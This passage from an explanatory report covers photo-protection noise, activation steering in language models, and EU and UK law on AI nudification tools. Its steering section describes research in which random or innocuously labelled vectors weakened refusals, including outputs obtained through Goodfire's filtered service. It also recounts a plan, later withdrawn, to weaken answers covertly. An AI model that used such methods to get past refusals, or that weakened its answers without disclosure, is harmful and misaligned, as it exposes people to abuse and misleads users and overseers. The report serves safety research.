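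The person posting the photo can't know which region will be edited, because editing programs choose regions in different ways and the regions vary in size. As the mismatch grew, AdvPaint's score fell from 0.951 to 0.739, then to 0.457 and 0.283. The team calls this a collapse, which slightly overstates the drop, since an unprotected photograph scored only 0.110 at the largest mismatch. These scores are averages over hundreds of pictures, so someone who protects a photo can't tell whether that particular photo would resist editing, and an abuser can try again if the first attempt fails.

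The study also helps explain why earlier results looked better. Researchers had mostly judged these methods by how much protecting a photo changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. By that measure, a method can count as a success even if the edit still produces a nude, just in a different pose. In *BODYBENCH*, the two usual pixel measures barely correlated with the defence score (−0.16 and −0.18).

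All these results come from one inpainting model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the four methods were built to resist. Qiwei and colleagues expect the protection to be weaker against other models, because the noise is tuned to one model. They didn't test instruction-based editors such as Grok, or whether the protection holds when an abuser first tries to remove the noise. Their nudity detectors also tended to miss exposed skin in noisy pictures, so the real scores may be lower than the published ones.

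### Who has to protect the photograph

Photo protection leaves the work to the person who might be harmed, who has to know that the tool exists and use it on every picture before posting. Son, Lee and Woo report in *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* that PhotoGuard needed 19 minutes and 25 gigabytes of graphics memory for each photograph, while their own method took under six minutes on a data-centre graphics card. For 200 photographs, that is about 63 hours with PhotoGuard and up to 20 with the faster method. DiffVax avoids most of this computation, but it protected photographs poorly in *BODYBENCH*.

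Protecting the photos a woman posts herself wouldn't cover pictures that friends, schools or employers post, or the ones already online. Once protection is available, people may also ask a victim why she didn't use it. Victims already have to find and report the abusive images themselves, and protecting photos would add a task before any abuse has happened.

In *Position*, Qiwei and colleagues acknowledge the objection that weak protection gives people false hope, but reply that protection only needs to make misuse harder. Someone who can make a fake nude in minutes for almost nothing might give up if it took skill. The researchers think teenagers and former partners are the most likely to be put off.

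The argument that photo protection adds friction would be stronger if the people misusing photos ran the models themselves. Many use undressing sites, whose operators have the skill and a financial reason to get past protection. Once an operator finds a way past it, that method can serve every customer. Protection might cause more friction on a mainstream editor whose owner isn't trying to defeat it, but that owner can also refuse the request.

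Social networks could add the noise to every photograph at upload. People would then be protected without doing anything, and a company that can afford it would pay. But none of the four methods is reliable enough yet to justify altering everyone's pictures. X would also be an odd place to start, since it would be protecting its users' photographs from an editor that its parent company runs.

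## Activation steering in language models

The controls described so far give an image model an extra input, such as a map, a mask or a photograph. Activation steering leaves the input unchanged and instead changes the numbers a language model computes as it runs. A filter that checks only the prompt can't detect this, though a filter on the finished answer may catch the result. Companies and researchers have promoted steering as an unusually precise control, and several teams have since tested how it affects a model's refusals.

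### Adding a vector

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Steering changes the list at a chosen layer:

x → x + αv

Activation steering replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a vector of the same length and α sets the strength. In an invented example with only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 4), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 5. The program adds (3, 0, 4), so the next layer receives (5, −1, 8). The program adds the same vector at every token, and the later layers process the altered numbers as usual. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 turns steering off. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense.

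One common way to find a useful v is to compare two sets of activations. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ only in the trait of interest, runs the model on both, and averages the differences:

v = average of (activation with the trait − activation without it)

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to refusal, subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The result, known as the refusal direction, strongly influenced whether models refused.

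The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called features, in a very large dictionary of directions. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as Python code, so developers can label them. To steer with a feature, the developer uses its direction as v.

### Why it looked better than retraining

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* contrasts steering with fine-tuning, in which further training turns one black box into another, and calls steering "a precise, surgical change".

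Steering has advantages over fine-tuning. The weights stay the same, so the developer can undo the change at once or apply different vectors for different customers. The developer sets the strength with a single number and, with a labelled feature, can read what the change is supposed to do. However, the label describes when the feature becomes active, and it may be a poor guide to the full effects of turning the feature up.

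### Random and harmless directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured one such side effect in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. Without steering, the models refused all 100. When the researchers steered the models in random directions, which have no intended meaning, compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

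The largest test ran all 100 requests with each of 1,000 random vectors, for a total of 100,000 answers per model. The steering strength was moderate, and at the setting used for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1%. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. When people checked 100 answers it had judged harmful, they agreed with 94 of those judgments.

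The team then did the same with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and type of vector | Average compliance | Vectors that unlocked at least five requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 4.6% | 387 of 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, labelled features | 4.6% | 353 of 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 3.8% | 313 of 1,000 |

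The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that unlocked at least five requests, but one of its figure captions gives 668. The lower figure is more likely to be right. Each feature unlocked 4.6 requests on average, and a few unlocked 25 or more. If two thirds of the features had unlocked at least five, the median would be above the average, which is unusual when a few extreme cases pull the average up. The lower count is also close to the one for random vectors.

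Features and random directions did equally well in this test partly because the team steered them at different layers. When it used the same layer and strength on a single request, features raised compliance by one to four percentage points more than random directions did.

The features that weakened refusal most had innocuous labels about topics such as grammar, list-making and branding, so a moderator who removed every feature with a dangerous-sounding label would have missed them all. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests wouldn't work well either. The worst feature unlocked only 35 of the 100 requests, 183 features unlocked none, and a feature that worked on one category of request usually didn't work on another.

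The type of request also mattered. With random steering, Llama complied with 13% of requests in the fraud and deception category but only 0.1% of those about sexual content, so a figure like 4.6% can include categories with very different rates. The results for labelled features come from one small model and one layer, so other models may behave differently.

### When the developer does the steering

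The company that runs a chatbot can steer it, but most users can't. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer steers a model for a useful purpose and an attacker can only send it messages. They call the resulting loss of safety an externality because the developer benefits while others bear the risk.

The researchers made two vectors for each of three open models. The first was meant to stop needless refusals. To find it, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful reply, then used the direction that separated the two. The second made the model answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They derived it by comparing activations with and without an instruction to use JSON.

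Compliance steering cut the share of harmless requests that Google's Gemma 7B refused from 18% to 1%. Steering for JSON raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B and from 69% to 81% in Gemma.

The team then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests in plain words. Llama 3 8B complied with 2% of them before steering and 38.5% with the compliance vector. Llama 2's compliance rose from 0% to 11.5% with the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with safety.

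The vectors also helped attackers who used automated tools to reword requests. The table shows how often three published tools succeeded against Llama 2.

| Tool | Requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The last two rows rest on few cases. With the JSON vector, PAIR's successes rose from five to seven, which could easily be chance. The first row is better supported, though that row's tool already succeeded three times in four without steering.

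It isn't very surprising that the compliance vector weakened safety, since it is by construction the reverse of a refusal vector and the developer applied it to every request, harmful or not. The JSON result is more worrying, because a company could add such a vector to please business customers and see no reason to repeat its safety tests.

Xiong and colleagues tried building the compliance vector from a mix of harmless and harmful requests, and early results suggest that this reduces the loss of safety while keeping most of the benefit. They also recommend that developers treat a steering vector as a change to the product and test the steered model before release, then again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Providers could easily do this, since they already test new models.

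### Directions that raise and lower refusal

A third study, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), shows that steering can also make a model refuse more. The team made vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them chosen for its connection to refusal. They steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on JailbreakBench, using plain requests and two simple, well-known attack templates.

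Depending on the trait, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With plain requests, the change was usually under 15 points, but Qwen 14B complied with 4% of harmful requests unsteered and 42% when steered toward self-awareness.

The trait's name was a poor guide to the effect. Steering toward sycophancy made attacks easier, as one might expect. But a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models harder to attack, and it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, apparently because it made the models refuse more of everything. A developer who looked only at attack success would have counted this as a safety improvement.

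### Is the refusal direction to blame?

The studies disagree about why this happens. Li and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. They measure overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In five of the six models, the overlap predicted the effect well, accounting for 85% to 91% of the variation among vectors for one of the two attack templates. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it did not predict the effect. The effect was steeper in larger models. In Qwen 32B, moving the cosine from 0 to −0.1 added about 19 percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength, or 29 points at the highest strength tested. In Llama 2 7B, the same change added about 5.5 points. The correlations are strong, but each rests on few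 vectors. The statistics published for Qwen 3B imply only about nine.

Korznikov and colleagues made the same comparison for the 30 features that weakened refusal most and found an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so these features overlapped with the refusal direction hardly more than random vectors would. The researchers conclude that steering interferes with how the model arrives at a refusal, and note that it did the most damage in the early and middle layers.

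Both findings can be right because they concern different vectors. Li and colleagues used vectors for character traits, several of which plausibly involve how readily a model goes along with a user. That overlap with compliance explains why one such vector raises attack success and another lowers it. Korznikov and colleagues used random directions and features about ordinary subjects, and they started from models that refused everything, so their test could detect only a weakening of refusal. Their added vector was also large, between half and three quarters as long as the average activation, and could have disturbed many processes at once.

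Li and colleagues' own repair experiment suggests that overlap is only part of the cause. They removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

new v = v − (overlap of v with r) × r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The side effects typically shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models, but they should have disappeared if overlap were the whole cause. In Qwen 14B, under one attack, the average change in attack success fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

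Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remainder. Later layers may recreate the part that was removed, or refusal may depend on several directions, of which the team measured only one. The second explanation has some support. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) looked for several refusal directions in each model and found that the main one mattered most. In Qwen 3 8B, steering along the second direction produced refusals on some sentences but soon made the output garbage, and steering along the fifth produced no refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions did not fully capture refusals unrelated to safety.

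Extra directions can't easily explain the damage from random vectors, though. With five refusal directions, a random vector would typically have about √(5/4096), or 3.5%, of its length in the space they span. So overlap probably explains much of the difference between character traits, while a more general disruption causes the weaker refusals that can follow strong steering in almost any direction. Researchers could check this by removing the refusal component from Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors and repeating the test. If compliance stayed near 4.6%, overlap would not be what weakened the refusals.

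Xiong and colleagues' explanation fits either account. A model's first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", usually indicates whether it will refuse or help. They compared the steered and unsteered models token by token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests. Any vector that makes the model less likely to open with a word like "Sorry", including one that makes it open with a JSON bracket, could therefore greatly affect the rest of the answer.

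Overlap apparently isn't the whole cause, so companies that offer steering have to test each steered version of the model on many harmful requests or check every finished answer. If it were, they could compute one number for each vector and reject the bad ones in a fraction of a second.

### Steering as a defence

The same technique can make models safer. The simplest method is to add the refusal direction to every request, but this also pushes the model to refuse harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) therefore trains the steering to add almost nothing to harmless requests and a refusal vector to malicious ones. It blocked more than 90% on average across a range of known jailbreak attacks, while adding the refusal vector directly blocked 100% in most cases. The lower rate is roughly the tradeoff for refusing fewer harmless requests.

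*The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes a gentler approach called activation capping. The researchers found the direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from the other characters it can play, and set a minimum for the activation along that direction. If the minimum were 10, for example, the program would leave an activation of 12 unchanged and raise an activation of 4 to 10. Choosing the minimum so that a quarter of normal measurements fell below it gave the best balance between reducing harmful behaviour and preserving the model's abilities.

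Capping is useful when nobody is attacking the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model gradually drifted away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. The test is one of the clearest examples of precise control limiting accidental harm, which the image studies hardly examined.

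Developers also steer models to study them. According to the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic suppressed its model's internal signs of recognising a test, because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises one. Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explored whether steering could reduce social bias.

Like the SafePatch add-on for image models, these defences work only where the operator leaves them on. They also need the same testing as any other steering. *AlphaSteer* tested its defence against existing attacks, and attackers may adapt once a defence is in use.

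### Who can steer

Anyone who runs an open model can steer it, because the activations are on their own computer. People without the skill or hardware can use Neuronpedia, a public website for studying the inside of models. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a visitor picks a model, searches for a feature by its description and moves a slider. Signed-in users can also enter a custom vector. Using the site is much easier than writing code, though it is designed for research and supports only certain models.

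Users of closed models can steer them only if the provider allows it, and few do. The most serious attempt to sell steering as a product was Goodfire's Ember, launched in December 2024, which let customers search and adjust features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B over the internet. Early users included Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Customers could describe the behaviour they wanted, and an automatic mode would suggest which features to adjust and by how much. Goodfire also promoted steering as a defence against jailbreaks, with Ember turning up a refusal feature when it detected an attempt.

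McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three safeguards the company used from the start. Goodfire removed features associated with harmful, explicit or malicious content, filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs, and required safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested these limits through Goodfire's public service. They chose a feature with a harmless label that had done badly in their own experiments and used the service's default strength. The model complied with several harmful requests, sometimes after a disclaimer that it wouldn't. Removing features by topic couldn't have prevented this, because the label gave no reason for suspicion. Goodfire's filters on requests and answers should have prevented it but evidently didn't. The researchers published only a handful of examples, so how often the filters failed is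 unknown.

Goodfire no longer offers the service. In a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company announced that it had deprecated its demonstration interface and API, but gave no reason. Nothing suggests that *The Rogue Scalpel*, whose first version appeared in September 2025, prompted the decision.

The features remained available after Goodfire ended its Ember service. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that the company released the underlying sparse autoencoders for both models in January 2025. Neuronpedia later added initial support for the larger one. Goodfire could check requests while it hosted the control, but a user who steers with these files at home has none of Ember's filters.

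Anthropic kept much tighter limits. The Golden Gate demonstration lasted 24 hours and offered one feature that Anthropic had chosen, with no slider. Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a steering API beta. Those it accepted could adjust only a subset of Claude's features and could not use the tool in customer products. They had to agree not to use steering to cause harm or get around Claude's ethical training, and to accept that Anthropic might monitor them and withdraw access at any time. There seems to be no public record of how many people took part, whether anyone broke the rules or what became of the beta.

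Like OpenAI's first release of DALL-E 2, Anthropic's beta was limited to a small group of known users who could lose their access. It accepted only applicants and barred commercial use, so it would have been a poor way to cause harm, but it was also of little use to businesses.

### Steering that users couldn't see

In June 2026, Anthropic reserved the right to steer Claude Fable 5, a public model and its newest at the time, without telling users. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted a passage from the original system card about requests for help with building frontier language models. For those requests, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors", or small-scale fine-tuning, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The passage doesn't make clear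 how much Anthropic would rely on steering compared with the other methods.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports critics' view that a tool should either do what a user asks or admit that it won't. Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The revised system card describes a visible safeguard that passes such requests to a less capable model. It also reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model. According to Anthropic, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

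The dispute was more about openness than danger, but it shows that a provider can use steering to restrict a model in ways users cannot notice. Users who get an ordinary refusal know to look elsewhere or appeal, while those who get a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. Outside researchers who test the model may also wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

### Has anyone used steering for abuse?

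Nobody has publicly traced a case of real abuse to activation steering. The harmful answers in all three studies came from researchers' tests, including those produced through Goodfire's service. By contrast, victims of the image tools appear in lawsuits, regulators' files and millions of posts.

This is probably partly because abusers have easier options. Someone who wants a language model without refusals can download one of the thousands advertised on Hugging Face as having no safeguards and prompt it as usual. Some of their makers may have used a related method that permanently changes the weights, but the people who download them do no steering. Finding a good vector, layer and strength takes more work, and the output may be less coherent.

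The absence of known cases is also weak evidence, because a phishing email looks the same whether or not someone steered the model that wrote it. A company that steers its own product could weaken the product's refusals without knowing, and victims of a resulting scam would have no way to find out. Given Xiong and colleagues' findings, this accidental weakening is the most plausible route to harm, because it requires no skill from the abuser. Researchers could look for it only if companies disclosed which products they steer, and few do.

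## Who the law holds responsible

A company that steers its own chatbot and weakens its refusals can hardly blame its customers. Image tools make responsibility harder to assign, because the user may pick the photograph, paint over the region to change and choose the pose. The more of these choices users make, the more easily a provider can call the result the users' work. X, for example, blamed users for their prompts after the Grok images of January 2026, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

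### Does control make the user the author?

The best argument for X's position treats the model as an instrument. Nobody holds a pencil maker responsible for a forged signature, because the forger controls everything the pencil draws. A model given a vague prompt is not much like a pencil, since it determines most of what appears in the picture. Masks, pose skeletons and depth maps let the user control much more of the picture. By this argument, if an editor gave the user complete control, the user would bear all the blame for the result.

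In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office examined part of this argument in detail. American copyright protects only what a human author made, so the Office had to decide how much control over an AI system makes its user an author. It concluded that prompts alone don't give enough control, at least as the systems then worked. In one example, a long prompt described a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. It didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the model gave the cat a human hand that nobody had requested. The Office compared repeatedly rewriting a prompt to rolling dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

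On the Office's reasoning, authorship grows with the precision of the user's control. If people upload their own drawing and it remains recognisable in the output, they have authorship of at least that part. The Office also found that Midjourney's tools for regenerating a chosen region can let a user select and place individual elements, though whether that amounts to authorship depends on the case.

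Blame doesn't grow with a user's control over the image in the way authorship does. Copyright depends on who decided the details of the picture, whereas blame depends mostly on what a person intended or should have foreseen. A man who uploads a classmate's holiday photo to an undressing site and presses a button intends to make a fake nude of a woman who hasn't agreed to it. By the Copyright Office's reasoning he is the author of nothing, since somebody else took the photograph and the software invented the body. Yet hardly anyone would consider him less to blame than someone who spent an afternoon masking and redrawing the same picture by hand.

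X's argument also assumes a fixed amount of blame, so that more for the user means less for the provider. Responsibility rarely works that way. For example, a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gunman planned the robbery.

Control does matter as evidence of what the user intended. A mask painted over a dress shows that intent more clearly than a bland prompt does. Leng and colleagues' gender-neutral requests often produced pictures of women, but it would be unfair to say the user chose that. Finer control makes it harder for a user to claim that the result was an accident, but it does not help the provider avoid responsibility.

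### When a provider shares the blame

American courts have a well-known test for carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

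Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image editor handles a million edits, 100 of them abusive, and that each abusive edit does $1,000 of harm. A filter that catches 80 of them prevents $80,000 of harm. It costs $1,000 to run and wrongly refuses one harmless edit in a hundred, or about 10,000. If each refusal causes a user 50 cents' worth of annoyance, that adds $5,000, for a total cost of $6,000. The provider would be careless not to use the filter. If only five of the edits were abusive, the same filter would catch four, prevent $4,000 of harm and not be worth its cost.

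Putting a price on humiliation is crude, but the example shows what the parties usually dispute. Providers rarely deny that abuse is foreseeable, and they could hardly do so after DeepNude appeared in 2019. They can more reasonably argue that abuse is rare among their users or that filters block too many legitimate edits. Providers hold most of the evidence needed to test both claims.

Another objection is that holding the makers of general tools liable for misuse would deprive everyone of the tools' many good uses. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1984, when it held that Sony wasn't liable for selling video recorders that could copy films, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had promoted its software for copying music illegally. An undressing site resembles Grokster, while ChatGPT's photo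 editor looks more like the video recorder. But Sony couldn't see what people recorded. A provider that runs its editor on its own servers receives every photograph and instruction, so it can refuse an abusive edit without taking the tool away from anyone else.

### What the EU banned

European law used to deal with fake nudes mainly after someone had made them. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the new rules, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers perceived a "lacuna", or gap, in how the law addressed deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that takedown rules require victims to find and report the images, and that the toughest rules cover only the biggest platforms, although smaller sites, many of them offshore, do most of the damage.

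Their own evidence comes from searching for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They report that roughly one in six of the women is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The words "associated with" are important, because they found manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that showed the person's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. These pages are disturbing in their own way, because they advertise a tool by naming a target. Others had only leftover search results, some of which may never have led to real material.

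The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to intervene earlier, through prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Such material is lawful if the depicted person consents, but only if the consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and has no exception for consent. It exempts only activities that national law treats as legitimate, such as police work or testing whether a system complies with the ban.

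A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- It offers a system intended to make the banned material.
- It offers a system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

This goes further than the Sony ruling, because a general editor's lawful uses don't excuse its provider for leaving out safeguards. The condition about technical modification also makes the provider's responsibility depend on how easy the tool is to use, regardless of how precisely the user can control the picture. The provider has to prevent fake nudes that anyone can make with an upload and a sentence, but if making one takes real engineering, responsibility shifts to whoever did the engineering.

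The regulation's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abusive use and acting on reports. These are most of the checks available to a provider that runs its own servers. The safeguards must match the state of the art, but how well they must work is less clear, because the article itself requires them to "reliably prevent" the material while the explanatory text accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the better variant produced a violating picture for about one in 200 hostile sexual prompts. That rate looks adequate under the explanatory text but debatable under the article.

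Systems built to make intimate images must also have a reliable way to get and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox ticked by whoever uploads the photo can't do this. Sora's likeness feature, in which people recorded themselves and decided who could use the recording, came much closer.

### What the ban leaves out

The explanatory text limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area and anus, and to exposed buttocks and female breasts. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. A fake that puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini therefore falls outside the ban, although bikini pictures did much to make Grok notorious. Fewer than half of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues' spring sample involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, so X could probably produce a sizeable share of them legally under this provision.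 A fake picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab would probably be legal too.

A narrow definition lets clothes shops offer virtual try-ons without collecting explicit consent. It is also easier for filters to apply, because they can detect an exposed breast more reliably than humiliation. But abusers can make content that falls just outside the definition, and a provider that does only what the law requires would allow it.

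The law puts little responsibility on users. The new rules forbid using a system to make the banned material, including by getting around a lawful editor's safeguards. They don't cover people who make it by accident or who use a poorly protected editor for ordinary pictures. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* also reproduces a general clause of the AI Act that exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from users' duties. This exemption seems to apply to a teenager who uses AI on a phone to undress a classmate in a picture, at least until the picture is shared in a group chat.

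Criminal law still applies to such users. A 2024 EU directive requires member states by June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive covers pictures that someone creates and then makes public, so a person who keeps a fake nude private may commit no crime unless national law goes further. For private users, the EU has therefore done nearly the opposite of what X proposed, and placed most of the new responsibility on the companies that supply the tools.

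### Fines and guidance

The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For most companies the higher figure is the limit. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million.

For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower figure applies. An undressing site that takes €2 million a year would owe at most €140,000, or less than four weeks' revenue. Parliament meant this rule to protect start-ups, but it also limits fines for the businesses the ban targets. Authorities can hurt these businesses more by ordering their systems off the market, if they can find the operators.

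On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the ban, which runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission's general guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions, published in February 2025, predate the ban and don't bind the courts.

### General editors, open models and hosts

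Providers such as OpenAI and Google already block many requests for nudity, so the ban probably changes little for them beyond making their safeguards a legal duty. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that if a chatbot lacks adequate protection, the ban applies only to the part that generates the forbidden material. A provider could therefore switch off its image editor and keep the rest.

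Responsibility is harder to assign when a model's weights are open. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, had warned lawmakers against making developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, arguing that this would paralyse open research and leave the market to the large corporations that already dominate it. The final rules partly address this concern. The corrections expected of a developer depend in part on how the system was released, since nobody can repair copies on other people's computers. Koever adds that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system.

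A developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Stable Diffusion's original safety classifier was easy to turn off. If turning it off isn't a significant modification, a developer who releases a similar package today has to expect people to do it and needs safeguards built into the weights. If it is, a removable filter may be enough. The developer's best defence may be the distinction between a model and a system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only the weights can therefore argue that the prohibition applies to whoever builds an app on them.

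The ban applies even less directly to hosts, because it covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. On Hugging Face, the author of a Space publishes it, and the company supplies storage and computing. By the same reasoning, an adapter of an actress isn't a system at all. The EU's other main instrument, the Digital Services Act, applies to online platforms and search engines. It was suited to Grok on X, but Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that it is of no use against undressing apps outside its scope. Neither law fits a Space on a large host well, though the Commission's final guidelines could still clarify this.

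Shultz and colleagues want lawmakers to fill the gap by requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This would reach the businesses that undressing sites depend on, but it would also make those businesses judge which image editors are dangerous. Daffalla and colleagues found that harmful face-swap apps look just like harmless ones, which suggests that many businesses would judge badly.

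### The first day of the ban

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz could still open nine of the ten most visited undressing sites from Germany and Italy. They ran the test for the publication Indicator, and Mantzarlis (2026) describes it in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. Other reports of the finding that week came from the same test. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

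A press release from Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) credits the finding to Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, where Shultz co-wrote the study of members of the European Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) says Green politicians commissioned the research. This is a single test, and the politicians citing it had an interest in quick enforcement. Still, it is easy to check whether a website opens, and nobody seems to dispute the result. The one site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

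Mantzarlis and Shultz also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable real people and the woman didn't exist. A site that could perfectly recognise invented people could lawfully have accepted the picture. Such a system is very unlikely, since the sites' main precaution seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent, but a regulator would have to prove that the sites don't have one. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see fully how the sites process uploads, or letting them test with real photographs that volunteers have donated.

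At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open model. Under the EU rules, such a site's operator is clearly responsible for the service it sells. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused nothing when run without Alibaba's filters, so these operators may not have had to remove anything from the model.

One day is too short to judge a law, and most of these sites operate where an EU fine is hard to collect. The ban still applies to them because it covers providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

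The EU splits enforcement in a way that may favour the worst offenders. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and the Commission handles AI built into the largest platforms. Most undressing sites run on someone else's model, so national authorities supervise them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes these authorities as the primary enforcers. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties, according to Koever. Austria hadn't named an authority by the day the ban began, according to Grüne, and Ireland had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

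People find undressing tools through Apple, Google and Meta. NewsIreland.EU reports that the Commission has meanwhile sent all three formal requests for information about how they prevent these tools from spreading. These companies can act much faster than a court can reach an anonymous operator. Mantzarlis found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

### The United Kingdom

British law puts more responsibility on the user. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made by AI, was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting such an image without consent has also been a crime (Ofcom, 2026). The ban on requests matters because most people who wanted a fake nude on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied asked someone else to make it. People in Britain who do so now commit an offence even if nobody answers. British law also defines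 intimate images more broadly than EU law does, including images of people covered only by their underwear.

Police still have to identify the user, which is hard on an anonymous forum or when someone runs a downloaded model at home. The offence will probably be easiest to enforce when the victim and the user know each other, because the victim can guess who did it and the police can search that person's phone.

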